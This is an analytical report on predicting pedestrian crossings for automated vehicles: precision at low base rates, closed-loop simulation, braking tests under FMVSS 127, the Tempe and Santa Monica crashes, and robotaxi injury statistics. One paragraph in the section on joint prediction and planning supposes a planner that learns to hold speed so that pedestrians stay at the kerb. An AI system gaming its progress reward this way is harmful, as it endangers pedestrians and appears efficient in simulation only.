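A predictor's precision can also fall on a new street simply because fewer people cross there. In PIE, about 28% of pedestrians crossed in front of the car. At that rate, 280 of 1,000 pedestrians would cross. With one forecast per person, a model with TrajFusionNet+'s precision of 0.86 and recall of 0.88 would correctly predict 246 of those crossings and raise false alarms for 40 of the other 720 people, a false-alarm rate of 5.6%.

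Now suppose that only 2% cross and the error rates stay the same. The model recognizes about 18 of the 20 who cross, but raises 55 false alarms among the other 980. Its precision is

18 / (18 + 55) ≈ 0.24

so three out of four warnings are false. With the weaker scores from joint training, a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.74, the figure would be 0.18. To keep a precision of 0.86 on this street without missing more people, the model would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5.6% to 0.3%.

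A car that passes 200 people near the kerb in an hour would therefore respond needlessly about 11 times, or once every five or six minutes. Hard stops at that rate would make the service unusable and endanger the traffic behind. The brief easing-off described earlier would delay the car by only about 0.3 seconds each time, or three to four seconds an hour. A predictor with these error rates could therefore trigger light slowing on a quiet street, but hard braking would need stronger evidence, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

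The change also affects calibration. A model that is perfectly calibrated where 28% of people cross will give probabilities that are far too high where 2% do. If the cues themselves mean the same thing in both places, a simple correction multiplies the odds of crossing by the ratio of the new base odds to the old:

new odds = old odds × (0.02/0.98) / (0.28/0.72)

Correcting for the local base rate changes a forecast of 60% (odds of 1.5) to about 7% (odds of 0.079). A fleet could estimate that rate by counting who crosses on each street.

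The error rates will probably differ at mid-block. Many people on a quiet street are plainly walking past, so a model may produce fewer false alarms for them than for the pedestrians in PIE. Faster traffic and the lack of signals would make other predictions harder. Measuring the actual rate requires hours of data from ordinary mid-block driving, including everyone who stayed on the sidewalk.

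## Simulation and test-track trials of yielding

The tests so far compare a forecast with what a pedestrian did in a recording. They can't show whether the forecast would have made a car yield better, because the car in the recording doesn't act on it. Testing this requires a closed loop, in which the car acts on the forecast and the pedestrian can respond.

### Forecasts that change what happens

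Suppose a model gives a woman waiting at the kerb a 60% chance of crossing. The car slows, she takes this to mean it is yielding, and she crosses. If the model had given her a 5% chance, the car would have held its speed and she would have waited. Each forecast would match the outcome that followed it, so the outcomes can't show which forecast was better.

A car's response to a forecast can also prevent the predicted crossing. If the car brakes sharply and a pedestrian steps back, the forecast is logged as a false alarm, although braking may have been right. In other cases, the car may slow while the pedestrian waits for it to stop. Because she hasn't moved, the model lowers its estimate of the probability that she will cross, and the car speeds up just as she steps into the road. A video benchmark can't reproduce this failure because the model's forecast has no effect on the next frame.

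### A controller that forecasts crossings

*Efficient Behavior-aware Control of Automated Vehicles at Crosswalks* (Jayaraman, Robert and colleagues, 2020) simulated cars approaching an unsignalized mid-block crosswalk at 31 to 36 mph. In one set of runs, the cars predicted whether a pedestrian would cross, and in the other they reacted only once the pedestrian had started crossing.

The forecasts come from the model the group had fitted to its virtual-reality crossings. The model has four states: approaching the crosswalk, waiting, crossing and walking away.

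A pedestrian who is approaching or waiting starts to cross if they accept the gap. The model estimates the probability that they will accept it from much the same inputs as before, but without gaze. It makes the estimate only when a gap begins, just after the previous car has passed, and only for pedestrians in a "decision zone" from three metres before the crosswalk to one metre past it.

The controller then plans the car's next five seconds by minimizing a total cost:

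J = J_target + J_jerk + J_acc + J_speed

The four terms penalize ending short of the destination, changing acceleration abruptly, accelerating or braking at all, and deviating from the speed limit. Avoiding a collision is a requirement rather than another penalty. The controller draws one rectangle around the car and another around the pedestrian's predicted position, enlarges both to allow for uncertainty, and rules out any plan in which they overlap. Each calculation took about 25 milliseconds.

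The baseline car maintains its speed until a pedestrian starts walking into the road. It then always tries to stop, braking hard only if gentle braking would not be enough. Once the pedestrian has left its lane, the car accelerates again.

Each controller encountered 500 simulated pedestrians, about 80% of whom wanted to cross.

| | With forecasts | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0 | 4 |
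| Average closest distance to a crossing pedestrian | 33.7 m | 20.1 m |
| Average speed during the encounter | 30 mph | 21 mph |
| Average time to destination | 9.5 s | 11.1 s |
| Average acceleration | −0.5 m/s² | −1.9 m/s² |

The car with forecasts was quicker because it slowed early and rarely had to stop. In one example, it began to slow before the pedestrian stepped off the curb and accelerated again before they had crossed its lane. This saves time only if the pedestrian keeps walking. Some states also require drivers to stop at a crosswalk.

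The safety result is less certain. If both controllers had the same true collision rate, all four collisions would happen with the baseline controller about 6% of the time by chance. The simulated cars could also brake at up to 10 m/s², above the 7 m/s² used earlier for hard braking, and weaker brakes would probably have made the early warning more useful. The experiment compares forecasting with not forecasting, so it doesn't show whether a more accurate forecast would have helped more.

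The time saved depends on how many people want to cross, because the controller treats everyone approaching the crosswalk as intending to cross. By the published averages, it saved about 2.2 seconds for each person who crossed and lost 0.47 seconds for each person who didn't. At those rates, the baseline would be quicker if fewer than about 18% of the people near the crosswalk wanted to cross.

### Pedestrians away from the crosswalk

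The model assumes that pedestrians always use the crosswalk, which many people mid-block do not. Suppose a car travelling at 36 mph brakes at 5 m/s² to stop at the crosswalk. Ten metres before that point, its speed is still

√(2 × 5 × 10) = 10 m/s

or 22 mph. Someone who steps out there is outside the decision zone, so the model gives no warning of it.

There is no crosswalk opposite the pharmacy at which to place the model's decision zone. If the zone moved along the kerb with each pedestrian, everyone on the sidewalk would be inside one, and a controller that assumes they all want to cross would slow for all of them. The model would first need an estimate of whether a person wants to cross there, which the gap-acceptance formula from Athens also lacks.

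The model also assumes that a pedestrian's decision holds for the whole gap. Although the car responds to the pedestrian, a simulated pedestrian who has decided to wait keeps waiting even if the car slows to walking pace. Jayaraman and colleagues suggest that cars could signal their plans by lengthening or shortening the gap, but testing this would require pedestrians who can change their decisions during a gap.

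### Forecast error and driving performance

Researchers need closed-loop tests because a smaller displacement error does not reliably lead to better driving. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) compares predictors' errors with how well a simulated car drove using their predictions, under two planners: RVO, which picks a velocity that avoids collisions, and DESPOT, which searches through sampled futures. The usual error measures did not fully reflect driving performance. Scoring only the closest of several predicted paths was a better guide, but with DESPOT, larger errors still tended to accompany better driving, a correlation that is unlikely to be causal.

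A similar mismatch appears in the paths that cars plan. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) examines VaVAM, a model that plans a path directly from camera images, in a closed-loop simulator. Its plans were a median of 1.2 metres from the path a human driver had taken in runs that ended in a collision, compared with 2.0 metres in completed runs. This may be partly because collisions happen in slow, crowded scenes, where all paths are short.

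A correction method in the same paper raised VaVAM's closed-loop score by 16.5 points, though it moved the plans by only centimetres relative to the human path. It raised the score of another model, UniAD, by 9.5 points while moving its plans slightly further from the human path. The intersection rate, a measure of conflicts along the path, was highest in the middle of the plans. It was 1.2% at the first planned point, 8.2% at 2.5 seconds and 3.5% at the end.

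Errors in the middle of a forecast matter for pedestrians too. A person crossing a narrow street may be on one sidewalk at the start of a four-second forecast and near the other at the end. The final displacement error could be small even if the model is wrong by a second about when the person is in the car's lane.

According to *Measuring What Matters* (2025), simple error measures are often good enough where road users interact little, as on highways. Cars and pedestrians interact more at mid-block crossings, where the car's response can change where the person goes.

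### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

One remedy is to give more weight to errors that would change what the car does. *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (2021) proposes a method with three steps:

1. Learn from recordings of human driving a cost function that rates possible plans for the car.
2. Calculate how much this cost changes when another road user's predicted position moves slightly. This is the prediction's planning sensitivity, g.
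3. Multiply each displacement error by a weight that depends on the sensitivity.

*Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) uses the weight

1 + max(0, g of the predicted path − g of the actual path)

In the paper's example, two wrong forecasts have the same displacement error. One veers into the car's intended path and has a sensitivity of 0.90, while the other has a sensitivity of 0.21. The actual path has a sensitivity of 0.57, so the forecasts' weights are 1.33 and 1.00, respectively. The paper gives the difference as 25%, which is correct only as a share of the larger weight.

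This weighting has a serious flaw for pedestrian crossings because it gives extra weight to false alarms but not to missed crossings. Suppose a model predicts that a man will stay at the kerb, but he steps into the lane. The predicted path matters less to the car's plan than the actual one, so the difference is negative and the weight stays at 1. Using the absolute difference would fix this, and would change the weights in the example to 1.33 and 1.36.

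The 2025 survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* argues that metrics should penalize hazardous errors more heavily than harmless ones. Such a metric would still score forecasts against a recording in which the pedestrian responded to a different driver.

### Predicting and planning together

The survey also describes ego-conditioned prediction, in which the model makes a separate forecast for each plan the car could follow. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a woman will step out if the car holds its speed, and that the car would then hit her. If the car slows, the chance that she steps out rises to 50%, but the car can always stop in time. A planner that uses one forecast for both plans can't represent that slowing makes her more likely to cross but removes the danger. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* notes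 that benchmarks typically test forecasts made without the car's plan as an input.

Such forecasts are hard to learn from street recordings, because each recording shows only the plan the driver chose. Virtual-reality experiments can show the same person several plans. Closed-loop training is another option. During training on recordings, a model always starts from where a human driver was, but on the road it starts from wherever its last error put it. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) compares the two kinds of training by reporting collision rates and displacement errors every half second, up to six seconds ahead, which shows when the model trained on recordings starts to drift.

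Joint planning also creates a new risk. Pedestrians tend to stay at the kerb when a vehicle holds its speed, so a planner rewarded for making progress could learn to hold speed to keep them there. In simulation, this would look efficient and free of collisions. At a marked crosswalk it could mean failing to yield, and at any location it would be dangerous if the pedestrian stepped out anyway.

### Track tests of pedestrian braking

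Track tests use a real vehicle with its own sensors and brakes, so they include the detection and braking delays that most prediction studies leave out. The main US tests are in a federal standard, FMVSS 127, which covers automatic emergency braking on passenger cars and other light vehicles. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* lists these pedestrian tests:

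| Adult or child dummy | Car's speed | Dummy's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right | 10–60 km/h | 5 km/h | Day and night |
| Adult crossing from the left | 10–60 km/h | 8 km/h | Day |
| Child crossing from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | 5 km/h | Day |
| Adult standing in the lane | 10–55 km/h | 0 | Day and night |
| Adult walking along the lane | 10–65 km/h | 5 km/h | Day and night |

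The car holds its speed from four seconds before it would reach the dummy. It must then warn the driver, brake by itself and stop without touching the dummy. The road is dry, with no rain or fog.

IIHS runs similar tests for its consumer ratings. *Front crash prevention* describes a child who emerges from behind parked vehicles by day and an adult who crosses in the dark, both with the car travelling at 12 and 25 mph. The score depends on the average speed reduction over three runs. A car that stops in time twice from 25 mph and hits the dummy at 10 mph in the third run achieves 87% of the possible reduction, but it would fail the federal standard.

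### The child behind parked cars

In the federal version, two parked cars hide a child-sized dummy, which walks out one metre beyond them. The original rule placed the parked cars about a metre from the side of the tested car. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents manufacturers, objected that this left a narrow car only about 0.35 seconds to recognize the child and start braking from 50 km/h. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) gives the assumptions, and simple arithmetic reproduces the figure:

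1. The tested car is 1.57 metres wide, so the child walks 1.79 metres from the edge of the parked cars to the middle of its path. At 5 km/h this takes 1.29 seconds.
2. Braking at 0.9 g, or 8.8 m/s², the car needs 0.79 seconds of warning to stop from 50 km/h.
3. The braking force takes 0.3 seconds to build up, which costs about another 0.15 seconds.
4. This leaves 1.29 − 0.79 − 0.15 = 0.35 seconds.

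The Alliance calculated that only 0.15 seconds remained when the cars were positioned at the limits of their tolerances. NHTSA agreed that this was stricter than it had intended and moved the parked cars to at least 2.2 metres from the middle of the tested car's path. The tested car now has about 0.65 seconds by the same calculation.

The test therefore measures how fast the car detects the child and brakes, not how well it predicts the child's intention. Once the child appears, the car only has to assume they will keep walking.

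The test with an adult in clear view doesn't require the car to predict intention either. The dummy starts four metres from the middle of the car's path and takes at least 2.9 seconds to get there. With a half-second delay, a hard stop from 60 km/h needs 1.7 seconds of warning, so the car can wait to brake until the dummy is moving.

### Passing and failing

Manufacturers asked NHTSA to allow contact with the pedestrian dummy at up to 10 km/h, or to let a car pass the test if it avoided the dummy in, for example, five out of seven runs. The agency refused both requests. It estimated that about 4% of pedestrians hit at up to 5 mph would suffer moderate injuries and 0.4% would die.

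One successful run is weak evidence of reliability, because a car that hits the dummy in one run out of ten has a 90% chance of passing a single test. The agency can repeat the tests at any speed in the range, and the Alliance complained that it could keep testing until the car failed once. In research with three vehicles at 16 to 40 km/h, the moment the brakes came on varied by at least 0.15 seconds, or 1.7 metres of travel at 40 km/h.

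The standard also has two tests for false alarms, neither of which includes a pedestrian. In one, the car drives over a steel plate, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. The standard therefore tests recall for pedestrians but not precision, so a car that braked hard for everyone standing at the kerb could pass every test.

### Recent results and the US deadline

Cars do much better in pedestrian braking tests by day than at night. Teledyne FLIR's *FMVSS No. 127 Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Test Report* says that several standard 2024 vehicles passed all the daytime tests, but only a system with a thermal camera passed all the night ones. Teledyne FLIR sells thermal cameras, so it has an interest in that result. However, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* also reports that, in preliminary federal tests,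 model year 2025 vehicles had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light.

Manufacturers must comply with the standard by September 1, 2029, but on November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 1, 2031. Small manufacturers get an extra year under either deadline. NHTSA's administrator said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Two years earlier, the agency had called the 2029 deadline practicable, partly because one existing vehicle had met the performance requirements in NHTSA's tests. The agency is also asking for data on needless braking.

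Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the delay unnecessary, and confounding while the government is speeding up the deployment of autonomous vehicles (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). A court challenge to the rule has been on hold since February 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

*Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (IIHS, 2026) reports that nearly all new US vehicles up to 10,000 pounds have automatic braking under a voluntary commitment. The commitment concerned low-speed systems for rear-end crashes, so meeting it doesn't show that these vehicles brake for pedestrians.

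Federal safety ratings also cover pedestrian braking, starting with model year 2027. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* reports that 102 models passed the first pedestrian tests, but those tests measured how badly the hood and bumper injure a person, not whether the car brakes.

### International rules

Cars in Europe follow a separate UN rule on emergency braking, Regulation 152, which lets drivers switch the system off. Volkswagen gave NHTSA data from more than 30,000 such cars, whose drivers switched it off in fewer than 0.005% of trips. False alarms therefore seem rare enough for drivers to tolerate, at least in systems that act only in an emergency.

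The first global rules for fully driverless vehicles are more general. A UN body adopted them on June 24, 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) lists a manufacturer's main duties, which are to have audited safety management, run credible tests, provide evidence that its system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor its vehicles in service.

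For a city robotaxi, evidence of this kind would have to cover people who cross mid-block. It could include closed-loop simulations and records of needless braking, neither of which is part of FMVSS 127. The value of the simulations would depend largely on how closely the manufacturer's simulated pedestrians behave like real ones, and on whether the auditors can judge that.

### What a dummy on a rail can't test

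Under the federal procedure, the crossing dummy faces the way it is moving, and its legs start moving when its platform does. It reaches walking speed within 1.5 metres and keeps that speed until the test ends, even after the car has begun to brake. It does not turn its head towards the car, slow down at the kerb or abandon the crossing.

Forecasting models use cues such as head movements, which people often start making several seconds before they cross. A test-track dummy shows no such cues before it moves, so a car with an excellent behavioural forecast may score no better than one that only detects movement and brakes quickly.

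A simple addition to the present test would be a dummy that walks up to the kerb and stops. To pass the test at 60 km/h, a car 1.8 metres wide has to start braking hard when the dummy is about 1.5 metres outside its path. At that distance, a person who will stop at the kerb may look the same as one who will keep walking. Testing both cases would show how much a car brakes needlessly for the dummy that stops in order to avoid hitting the one that crosses.

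Tests with a programmed dummy can't measure how a car's slowing affects a pedestrian's decision to cross. To study this, researchers could connect a vehicle's software to a simulator with a real person in it, much as the Leeds experiment linked a driver and a pedestrian. The car and the person could then respond to each other, although the person would know that the car couldn't hurt them.

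## Crash investigations and fleet records

When an automated vehicle hits someone on a public road, investigators can use its logs to learn what the software detected and predicted beforehand. Federal investigators have published details of two such mid-block collisions, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and in Santa Monica, California, in 2026.

### What the software predicted in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system was travelling north on Mill Avenue in Tempe at about 45 mph. A 49-year-old woman was walking across the road from the median, pushing a bicycle. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. The median had signs against crossing there, but it also had a brick pattern that looked like a path.

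The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes without assigning blame, obtained the car's data from Uber. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline:

| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Standing still |
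| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Vehicle or unknown, changing several times | Standing still or along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane was usually assigned the goal of continuing along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Each time the class changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions, so it had no speed or direction for the woman. When the class stayed the same long enough to build a new track, the software predicted that she would travel along the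 left lane like a vehicle.

Uber's software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a mid-block crossing from the woman's measured velocity, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. Uber's test operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained them for such encounters.

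If the software had kept the woman's track and simply assumed that she would continue at the same speed, it would have predicted that she would be in the car's lane when the car arrived. The lane widths and her position at first detection suggest that she walked about nine metres in 5.6 seconds, or 1.6 metres per second. The prediction wouldn't have required data on where she was looking. On video, she looks towards the car only about a second before impact.

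The video benchmarks would not have revealed this failure, because annotators have already done the classifying and tracking that went wrong in Tempe.

### The one-second delay before braking

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or changing the braking force faster than a set limit, to prevent a collision. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second, it checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.

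The software recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres from the woman. Stopping in that distance would have required a deceleration of 8.4 m/s², even if the brakes had worked instantly. The car covered about 19 of the 22 metres during the second in which the software suppressed braking. Even after that, the software was designed to brake hard only if doing so would avoid the collision altogether. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The car had slowed slightly for a planned right turn and hit the woman at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

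Removing the suppression alone would have helped little, because the software could increase braking by only 5 m/s² each second and would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². Even if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph under that limit. After the crash, Uber removed the suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of an impact, and raised the limit to 20 m/s² per second. With those changes and no other delay, braking from the same point would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

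The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber had disabled partly because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations, the car would have slowed enough for her to walk clear without having to stop completely, and in the other three it would have hit her at less than 10 mph. However, the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

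### Whether a correct forecast would have stopped the car

The logged speeds and positions show how hard the car would have had to brake after a correct forecast. The table uses the same half-second delay as the earlier calculations and puts no limit on how fast the braking can build up.

| Time of forecast | Distance left | Deceleration needed to stop | Result of braking at 7 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
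| 5.6 s before impact | 107 m | 2.0 m/s² | Stops |
| 3.9 s | 74 m | 3.1 m/s² | Stops |
| 2.6 s | 50 m | 5.0 m/s² | Stops |
| 1.5 s | 28 m | 10.5 m/s² | Hits at 25 mph |
| 1.2 s | 22 m | 14.8 m/s² | Hits at 31 mph |

The car could have stopped by braking hard if it had correctly predicted the woman's movement at least about 2.0 seconds before impact, or by braking gently if it had done so at 4.0 seconds. Uber limited how quickly braking could increase, which would have moved the deadline for a hard stop to about 2.7 seconds before impact. The car had already tracked the woman for nearly three seconds by then.

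Uber ran a similar check with its September 2018 software. In that simulation, the system recognized her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. By then Uber had changed the software to include mid-block crossing among pedestrians' possible goals and to keep an object's track when its class changed. The simulation tested these changes together, so it doesn't show how much each one helped.

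The operator could also have prevented the crash. NTSB found that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before impact and back up about one second before it. NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking.

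That estimate seems conservative. NTSB appears to have required braking to start 2.1 seconds before impact, because a stop from 44 mph takes that long at the 0.92 g the car could achieve. But a braking car takes longer to cover the remaining distance, so full braking could have taken effect as late as 1.1 seconds before impact and still stopped the car in time.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, even though people are poor at watching for rare failures in an automated system. The system also did not alert the operator when suppression began, so the first warning came too late for her to stop the car.

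### A child hidden by a queue in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody on board struck a nine-year-old girl crossing 24th Street in Santa Monica. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) uses video to describe the events. The car had just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school and turned left. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were waiting in line at a stop sign.

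The girl got out of the last vehicle in the queue through its right rear door, on the side away from the robotaxi. She crossed quickly between that vehicle and the Chevrolet Suburban in front of it. The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but it hit her near its right headlight after she had crossed most of its width. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, its car detected a girl as soon as she began to come into view and slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. The NTSB's preliminary account confirms the initial speed but doesn't give the speed at impact.

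With a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², a car takes 7.4 metres and 1.2 seconds to slow from 17 to 6 mph. The car could have stopped completely with another half metre. Slowing to 6 mph removed about seven-eighths of the car's kinetic energy, which probably helps explain why the girl's injuries were minor.

### Waymo's comparison with an attentive driver

Waymo also says that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. It attributes this figure to a peer-reviewed model that it does not name. The model is probably NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), which Waymo describes elsewhere. NIEON represents a driver who is sober and already looking towards the danger, and Waymo uses it to judge how well its own cars avoid collisions.

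A comparison of this kind works as follows.

1. The model puts the human driver in the car's position, at the car's speed.
2. It sets the moment when the driver could first recognize the danger.
3. It adds the time the driver takes to respond and apply the brakes.
4. It assumes a braking rate and calculates the speed at which the car reaches the pedestrian.

Waymo's account doesn't give the response time or braking rate behind the 14 mph figure. But if the human and the car both brake at 7 m/s², the human has to start braking about 0.3 seconds later than the car to hit the girl at that speed. If the car's delay was half a second, the human's was 0.8 seconds, which is fast. A driver who took 1.5 seconds, the common assumption in crash reconstruction, would have hit her at the full 17 mph. Waymo therefore doesn't seem to have chosen an unusually slow human for the comparison.

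The model's weakness is its first step, which starts the imaginary driver at 17 mph. It therefore compares how quickly the human and the car respond, but doesn't test whether either should have been going slower. An attentive parent passing a queue outside a school at drop-off time might have slowed down before any child appeared, though many drivers would have gone faster.

The table changes one condition at a time, assuming that the girl appears when the car is 7.4 metres away.

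| Condition | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| As Waymo describes | 6 mph |
| Braking starts 0.3 seconds later | 14 mph |
| Car brakes at 5 m/s² instead of 7 | 10 mph |
| Car travels at 25 mph | 22 mph |
| Car travels at 15 mph | No impact |

The last result holds whatever the car's delay and braking rate were, as long as they stay the same. By the earlier impact-speed formula, a car that can slow from 17 to 6 mph in the distance available can stop from at least

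√(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph

If Waymo's figures are right, driving about 1 mph slower would have been enough.

### Speed near the school

The speed limit where the car hit the girl was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. At 17 mph, the car would have covered that distance in 1.6 seconds. It was within the limit at the moment NTSB describes, but it could legally have been driving more slowly.

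NHTSA (2026) opened a preliminary evaluation on January 28 to investigate whether the car had been cautious enough near a school at drop-off time. The agency is also examining how Waymo's system is meant to behave around schools, whether it obeys speed limits there, and what it did after the impact. The evaluation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA said other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. It said the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB later described a queue of vehicles at a stop sign.

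Slowing down would have delayed the robotaxi very little. If each queuing vehicle took up seven metres, the robotaxi needed 4.6 seconds to pass all five at 17 mph and would have needed 5.2 seconds at 15 mph. It would have needed about 11 seconds at 7 mph, the speed calculated earlier for a running child with two metres of clearance. A seven-second delay at every queue of parked or waiting cars would be impractical in a city, but it seems reasonable outside a school when children are arriving.

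Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion by early December 2026. In September, NTSB's page still described all aspects of the crash as under investigation. In November, NHTSA opened a separate recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

### Prediction in one case, visibility in the other

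Both cars had only about a second to respond once they recognized the danger. At its current speed, Uber's car was 1.2 seconds from the woman, and Waymo's was about 1.0 second from the girl, by the estimate above. A car at 17 mph needs almost exactly that long for a hard stop, but a car at 43 mph would still hit the pedestrian at about 31 mph.

The two cars had little warning for different reasons. Uber's sensors had detected the woman for more than four seconds, so a better forecast would have given the car enough time to stop. Waymo's car could not see the girl until she emerged, and waiting for the half-second of observation common in video-based prediction would have used up more than half of the remaining distance.

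The car was passing a queue near a school at 8:30 in the morning, so a forecast about the place could still have justified a lower speed. In Tempe, the software needed to predict what one particular person would do, and the road gave few general signs that people might cross. City staff counted 66 pedestrians in a day along that stretch, and the NTSB suspected that a nearby concert had raised the count.

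### Pedestrian injuries per mile

Two crashes are too few to show how often automated cars hit pedestrians. Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had 7 pedestrian crashes with a reported injury, or one every 39 million miles. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had 93 over the same distance in the same areas, or one every 2.9 million miles, so its cars' rate was 93% lower. The Santa Monica collision is presumably one of the seven, since the count includes minor injuries.

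Waymo marks the difference as statistically significant but doesn't give a confidence interval for pedestrian crashes. With 7 crashes, the usual 95% interval for a count runs from 2.8 to 14.4. If the benchmark of 93 is exact, that corresponds to a reduction of about 84% to 97%. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the difference, though errors in the benchmark could change its size.

The result has been stable as the fleet has grown. Waymo (2026) also reported a 93% reduction over 220 million miles up to March, compared with an earlier figure of 92% over 56.7 million. These results are not independent, because each total includes the miles in the previous one.

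Waymo built the benchmark from police-reported crashes and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in its operating areas, excluding freeways. It made two main adjustments. The first gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense areas. The second allows for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without the second adjustment, the benchmark would fall from 93 crashes to about 63, and Waymo's rate would still be 89% lower.

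The mileage data don't allow an adjustment for time of day, which matters for pedestrians because most pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. The comparison understates the advantage of Waymo's cars if they drive more at night than the average car, and overstates it if they drive less.

Waymo did this analysis itself. Its methods come from peer-reviewed papers, and it publishes the mileage and a list of the federal crash reports so that others can repeat the calculation. The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo says it can't calculate a comparable crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

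The miles are also too few to compare pedestrian deaths. The national rate implies about 0.6 deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even zero deaths would be weak evidence of a lower rate.

### An independent comparison

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers across all types of crash from 2021 to 2024, without using Waymo's benchmark. It used about 50 million driverless miles and 222 billion human-driven miles, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

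Companies have to report even minor crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA under a 2021 order, whereas people often don't report minor crashes to the police. To make the two comparable, Teoh and colleagues read the written account of each automated-vehicle crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They judged 22% to be at least possibly reportable. On this basis, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. For crashes with injuries, it was 81% lower, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

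Teoh and colleagues found reductions in all reportable crashes ranging from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two analyses count different crashes and cover different years, but their different benchmarks probably explain part of the gap. Teoh and colleagues used the average crash rate for the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most. The choice of benchmark may matter even more for pedestrian crashes, since pedestrians are concentrated in those districts.

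IIHS reached its own conclusions in the study but relied partly on mileage supplied by Waymo and crash reports written by the companies that operate the cars. Other companies publish little or no mileage, so researchers can't calculate their crash rates in the same way. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls for improvements to the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles.

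### Gaps in the crash reports

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify the written accounts in the federal reports and checked the results against the reports' coded fields. In at least 18 of 241 crashes with a coded injury, the written account omitted the injury. The accounts also seem to favour the operator's view of events. In 26 crashes, the damage showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party, but the language model classified only 7 of them that way from the text. Researchers who rely on such accounts to learn whether a pedestrian stepped out suddenly may get a similarly one-sided picture.

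Companies also code driverless trips differently. Waymo enters "none" for the driver, while Cruise, which has since stopped running robotaxis, listed a remote operator. In the 2021 to 2024 data, a search for reports with no driver finds 455 Waymo crashes and one other crash. Findings based on that search may therefore apply only to Waymo, not to driverless cars in general.

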